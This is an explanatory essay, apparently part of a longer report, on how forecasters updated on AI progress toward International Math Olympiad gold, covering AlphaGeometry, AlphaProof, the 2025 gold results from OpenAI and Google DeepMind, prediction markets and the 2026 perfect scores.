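The last column comes from a simple model in which an AI cannot win gold until someone builds a strong geometry program. The probability of gold is then the probability of such a program multiplied by the probability of gold once it exists. When the program appears, forecasters divide their old forecast for gold by the probability they had given the program. Someone who had put gold at 8% and the program at 85% moves to 8/0.85, or about 9%. Someone who had also put gold at 8% but the program at only slightly above 50% moves to about 15%. The model overstates the update a little, because an AI could in principle win gold on the other subjects alone.

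As evidence of skill at geometry, AlphaGeometry supports a ratio of about 1.2 for people who thought as Christiano and the jury member did. A ratio of 2 would suit someone who had seriously doubted that a machine could do olympiad geometry in time. The record of earlier programs made such doubts reasonable, but the two forecasters who had explained their reasoning about the olympiad most fully did not share them.

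A ratio of 2 or more would be justified if the method was likely to carry over to other subjects before July 2025. Trinh and colleagues argued that it eventually could. They gave examples from four other areas of mathematics in which the key step is to introduce something the problem does not mention, as an auxiliary point does in geometry. They also matched a geometry proof line by line with a proof of an inequality from the 1964 olympiad. Jason Rute, on the Lean message board, thought many areas might fit the pattern with some work. As a precedent, Rute mentioned programs that learn to integrate functions, in which a network guesses the integral and a routine calculation checks the guess by differentiating it.

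These examples show that proofs in other subjects can have the same form, but not that a program can find them. For each new subject, a developer would still need to build the four components described earlier, from a formal language to a traceback procedure. Combinatorics had the least developed formal language, and the jury member thought an AI would have to earn some of its remaining points there. Time was also short, since Trinh had spent four years on geometry and the last contest that counted for Christiano was 18 months away. A large team could have worked faster, but a forecaster would have had to think that fairly likely to justify a ratio of 2 on these grounds.

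AlphaGeometry was also evidence that a leading laboratory cared about the olympiad. This may have been the most relevant part of the news for Christiano, who had thought that theorem proving might progress quickly if people invested in it, and whose confidence about geometry had depended on somebody trying hard enough. A team with Google's computers had now tried, and the publicity was likely to encourage others.

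Still, the project's history makes it weaker evidence of a company-wide push than the DeepMind name suggests. According to a New York Times account quoted on the message board, Trinh developed the idea as a doctoral student and pitched it to two Google researchers, and Google then made Trinh a resident from 2021 to 2023. The paper had only five authors. Interest in the olympiad was also already public. The AIMO Prize had launched two months earlier, and a trader on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by 2024* had reported that somebody planned to enter the 2024 Grand Challenge. A ratio of about 1.5 seems fair for this evidence and the modest surprise about geometry combined.

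The figures 1.2, 1.5 and 2 are different readings of a single event, so it would be a mistake to multiply them together. For someone who had expected machines to do well at geometry and doubted that the method would spread quickly, 1.5 is reasonable for the whole result. It raises Christiano's probability of gold to about 12% and Yudkowsky's to about 22%, a noticeable change that still leaves gold unlikely on both views.

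In April 2024, Sinha and colleagues combined AlphaGeometry with Wu's method and solved 27 of the 30 problems. A commenter on the bet then went much further, writing that Yudkowsky "seems on track to win" because the average gold medallist had scored 25.9. For someone starting at Yudkowsky's 16%, gold would become more likely than not only if the evidence was over 5 times as likely in a world where an AI would win gold as in one where it wouldn't. Someone starting at Christiano's 8% would need a ratio above 11. Wu's method, which accounted for the two extra problems, is an algebraic method from the 1970s that works only in geometry, so solving them added almost nothing to the chance that an AI could solve the rest of the exam.

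## How was olympiad gold reached, and did geometry matter?

In July 2024, six months after AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind tried two new programs on that year's olympiad, and together they scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the only geometry problem. AlphaProof, which handles the other subjects, solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. Neither program solved either of the two combinatorics problems. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold threshold with language models that used no geometry engine.

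### One point short in 2024

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, the language of the Grand Challenge. At each point in a proof, a neural network suggests possible next steps and estimates how much work remains. A search program follows the most promising steps, and Lean rejects invalid ones. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for training, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and the network learned from each attempt that Lean accepted.

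AlphaProof also trains while solving a very hard problem. It generates simpler or more general versions of the problem, works on those, and returns to the original with an adjusted network. All three of its olympiad solutions needed two to three days of this process. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, so another Google model proposed hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones.

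AlphaGeometry had trained on randomly generated theorems, while AlphaProof started from problems that people had written. AlphaProof was weakest in combinatorics, where forecasters had expected trouble. It solved 20.3% of past olympiad problems in that subject, compared with 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra.

AlphaGeometry 2 kept the first version's design but improved its parts. Its formal language can also describe moving points and linear equations between angles, ratios or distances, which helped raise the share of IMO geometry problems it can express from 66% to 88%. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes an engine about a hundred times faster and a language model trained on about ten times as much synthetic data. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, the new version solved 84% of all IMO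 geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. That is about 42 of 50 problems, just above the average gold medallist's 40.9.

AlphaGeometry's proof of the 2024 problem depended on adding one point, which created a right angle and several pairs of similar triangles. The program finished 19 seconds after receiving the problem in its own language.

Without the geometry problem, DeepMind would have scored 21 points. The cutoffs that year were 29 for gold, 22 for silver and 16 for bronze, so it would have dropped from silver to bronze. AlphaProof could not easily have made up those points, because Lean's mathematical library had poor support for olympiad geometry.

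Geometry mattered even more under the terms of the bet. Only the geometry proof arrived within the Grand Challenge's time limit, so a strict marker would have given DeepMind 7 points. "One point short" also slightly understates the gap, because without partial credit, reaching the 29-point threshold requires a fifth complete solution.

The 2024 olympiad suited AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 badly. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, found that only three of the previous ten olympiads had two combinatorics problems as hard as those of 2024. If one of the 2024 combinatorics problems had been a geometry problem instead, AlphaGeometry 2 would probably have solved it. That would have raised the programs' combined score to 35 points, very likely enough for gold if the time limit is ignored.

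### The markets before the 2025 contest

Traders took the silver as a sign that gold was close, but they had lost much of their confidence by the following summer. The figures come from at least two play-money markets on Manifold, one about Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet and another, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, about the 2025 contest only. The surviving copies of the second market are undated, but they can be ordered by their number of traders.

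| Market | When | Chance of gold |
|---|---|---|
| The bet | After the July 2024 silver | 69% |
| The bet | Early 2025 | 85% |
| The bet | On or before 12 July 2025 | 45% |
| The bet | After OpenAI's announcement, 19 July 2025 | 93% |
| 2025 contest only (Manifold) | 52 traders | 77% |
| 2025 contest only (Manifold) | 216 traders | 52% |
| 2025 contest only (Manifold) | 318 traders | 38% |

One commenter remembered the odds falling from 50% to about 26% in roughly the week before the announcement, without naming the market.

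Some of the pessimism was reasonable. In spring 2025 the leading language models scored under 5% on the US olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO. A newer Google model soon reached about 25%, still far from gold. AlphaProof had done much better in 2024, but Google had published little about it since.

The last part of the fall looks like a mistake. The commenter who recalled 26% blamed the lack of news that anyone was attempting the exam. But the IMO had asked the companies working with it to hold back their results until after the contest, so traders should have expected no news even if an AI had won gold.

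Before the contest, Christiano posted his conditions for conceding on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He wanted a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold. The AI could write in ordinary language or a formal one, but had to keep to 4.5 hours for each day's problems. If it used ordinary language, it could submit only one proof per problem. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the exam, or run it a hundred times and report the run that won. Christiano would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible.

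In the note, he also called his forecast's list of the likeliest problem types, enough for gold in 10–20% of years, "a pretty good match" for what AI solved in 2024. He admitted that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. His original 8% chance of gold puts that result at about the 92nd percentile, so by his own account AI was already close to it.

### Gold in 2025

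Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the announcement. The model read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits and without tools or internet access. OpenAI credited general advances in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and in letting a model work longer on each problem.

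Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain that their model explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them. It also worked in ordinary language and kept to the time limit. Google's preparation was somewhat more specific to the contest, because the team gave the model good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on olympiad questions.

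Both models solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed Problem 6, a combinatorics problem. Only 6 of the 630 contestants earned full marks on it (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

Google's score is better verified than OpenAI's. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and the IMO's coordinators marked its proofs. OpenAI had three former medallists mark each proof and required them to agree. It also published the proofs, so outsiders could look for errors.

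Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, raised a different concern, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025). He pointed out that a team of students could do far better if they had days per problem, if their leader rewrote the questions, or if the leader submitted only the best of six attempts. The first two conditions applied to DeepMind's 2024 result but not to the 2025 results. For 2025, though, the companies disclosed too little to show how much computing they used or how their models chose among attempts, and the IMO's certificate covers only Google's answers, not the system that produced them. These gaps make it hard to compare the models with students, but they are a weaker objection to the claim that an AI could produce five correct proofs in the time allowed.

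The gold threshold was 35 points, so both companies met it exactly. Without Problem 2, the geometry problem, each would have had 28 points, the cutoff for silver. Geometry was therefore necessary for gold, but so was each of the other four problems they solved.

How the models solved Problem 2 is more informative. Before the contest, Epoch AI had written that language models usually handle geometry by giving the points coordinates and working through pages of algebra, a method that takes most human contestants too long. Afterwards, its *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) called Problem 2 a "total grind" and reported that both models ground through it. In Problem 1, which mixed combinatorics with geometry, the models also took paragraphs of algebra to prove something a person can explain in one sentence, that removing a line along the side of a triangular grid leaves a smaller version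 of the same problem.

The jury member who told Christiano in 2022 that long calculation would solve geometry problems was therefore closer to right than anyone who expected a successor to AlphaGeometry to earn those seven points. Given its record, AlphaGeometry 2 might well have solved Problem 2 too, but neither company needed it.

The clearest link between AlphaGeometry and the 2025 gold is the people who worked on both. Luong, who had worked on AlphaGeometry, led the technical side of Google's 2025 effort, and Trinh and several of AlphaGeometry 2's developers were among the main contributors. Their experience may have helped Google, but it cannot explain how a separate team at OpenAI got the same score.

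### How the bet ended

The market on the bet resolved to "yes" after Christiano confirmed that an AI had succeeded. Its rules required only one of the two men to acknowledge this, so Yudkowsky did not have to claim the win. The result also met Christiano's stricter definition, so nobody had to decide whether a later attempt on an old exam would have counted.

Language models won gold in a year when it required 35 points, whereas Christiano had worried most about a traditional theorem prover winning in a year with a low threshold.

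Christiano's other forecast, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, held up. The models failed Problem 6 in 2025. AlphaProof had solved Problem 6 in 2024, when only five contestants did, but that would not have counted even without the time limit, because Christiano's rule for picking the hardest problem selected Problem 3 that year, and AlphaProof failed it. Because the hardest problem went unsolved, Mowshowitz thought the outcome less clear-cut than the market's "yes". Christiano had written in 2022 that a gold without the hardest problem would move his wider views on AI in the same direction as solving it would, but by less.

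Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records later trades in a real-money market that priced "no" at 99.9 cents on the dollar. The market's rules counted a gold only if the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize showed that an AI had won. OpenAI and Google had entered neither, and their unreleased models did not meet the Grand Challenge's open-source rule, so the price is almost no evidence of whether traders believed the scores.

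### How much did the gold show?

Epoch AI had argued before the contest that medals are "a fickle metric", because students' scores set the threshold. It also expected geometry solutions to be weak evidence about general AI if they came from a specialised program working in such a narrow field, and not much better evidence if they came from a language model calculating with coordinates.

After the contest, Epoch AI argued that the gold had shown little new. On Evan Chen's difficulty scale, the five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and Problem 6 was rated 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. In May, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30, and in 2024 AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. The 2025 exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, the range in which the models could have demonstrated a new ability.

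AlphaProof's solution to the hardest problem it solved had not impressed Epoch AI much either. Human solvers build up a series of general facts about the function in the problem, while AlphaProof repeatedly applied the given condition in what amounted to a long case-by-case analysis.

Hardly anyone had forecast gold from a general language model. Epoch AI had given a 60% chance that a language model would solve at least three problems, and only a 5% chance that one would solve Problem 3 or 6 or find a creative solution. Both models that reached gold solved Problem 3. Greg Burnham, who wrote the forecasts, said he had not expected language models to get this good at proofs so soon. He added that Problem 3 was unusually easy, since more than 15% of contestants solved it, the highest share for a Problem 3 in ten years. OpenAI's result also surprised many of its researchers. Wei recalled predicting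 in 2021 that by July 2025 AI would score 30% on a much easier set of school competition problems.

The easy exam explains only part of the surprise, because easy problems also raised the students' scores and therefore the gold threshold. The models had to write five complete proofs without a mistake. Epoch AI accepts that this reliability was an achievement, particularly because no computer was checking the steps. Reliability was most of what mattered for the bet, since a contestant can win gold without an original idea if careful work solves enough of the problems.

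Mowshowitz thought the method mattered more than the medal, because a general model that can write long proofs may also get better at other tasks that are hard to check. Forecasters who had been watching geometry probably found the use of a general model the most unexpected part. Christiano, Yudkowsky and their readers had spent much of their time discussing which olympiad subjects a machine could master, and one general model solved problems in all four.

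### The 2026 olympiad

In July 2026, AI systems earned perfect scores, so the gold threshold and the mix of subjects no longer mattered. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) were the first to announce perfect scores. Chen (2026) reported on Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

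Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and Xiaohongshu sent its model's solutions to the IMO's organisers for marking. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that an American investor tested four other systems on the exam, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. His test was informal, but it suggests a perfect score was no longer unusual.
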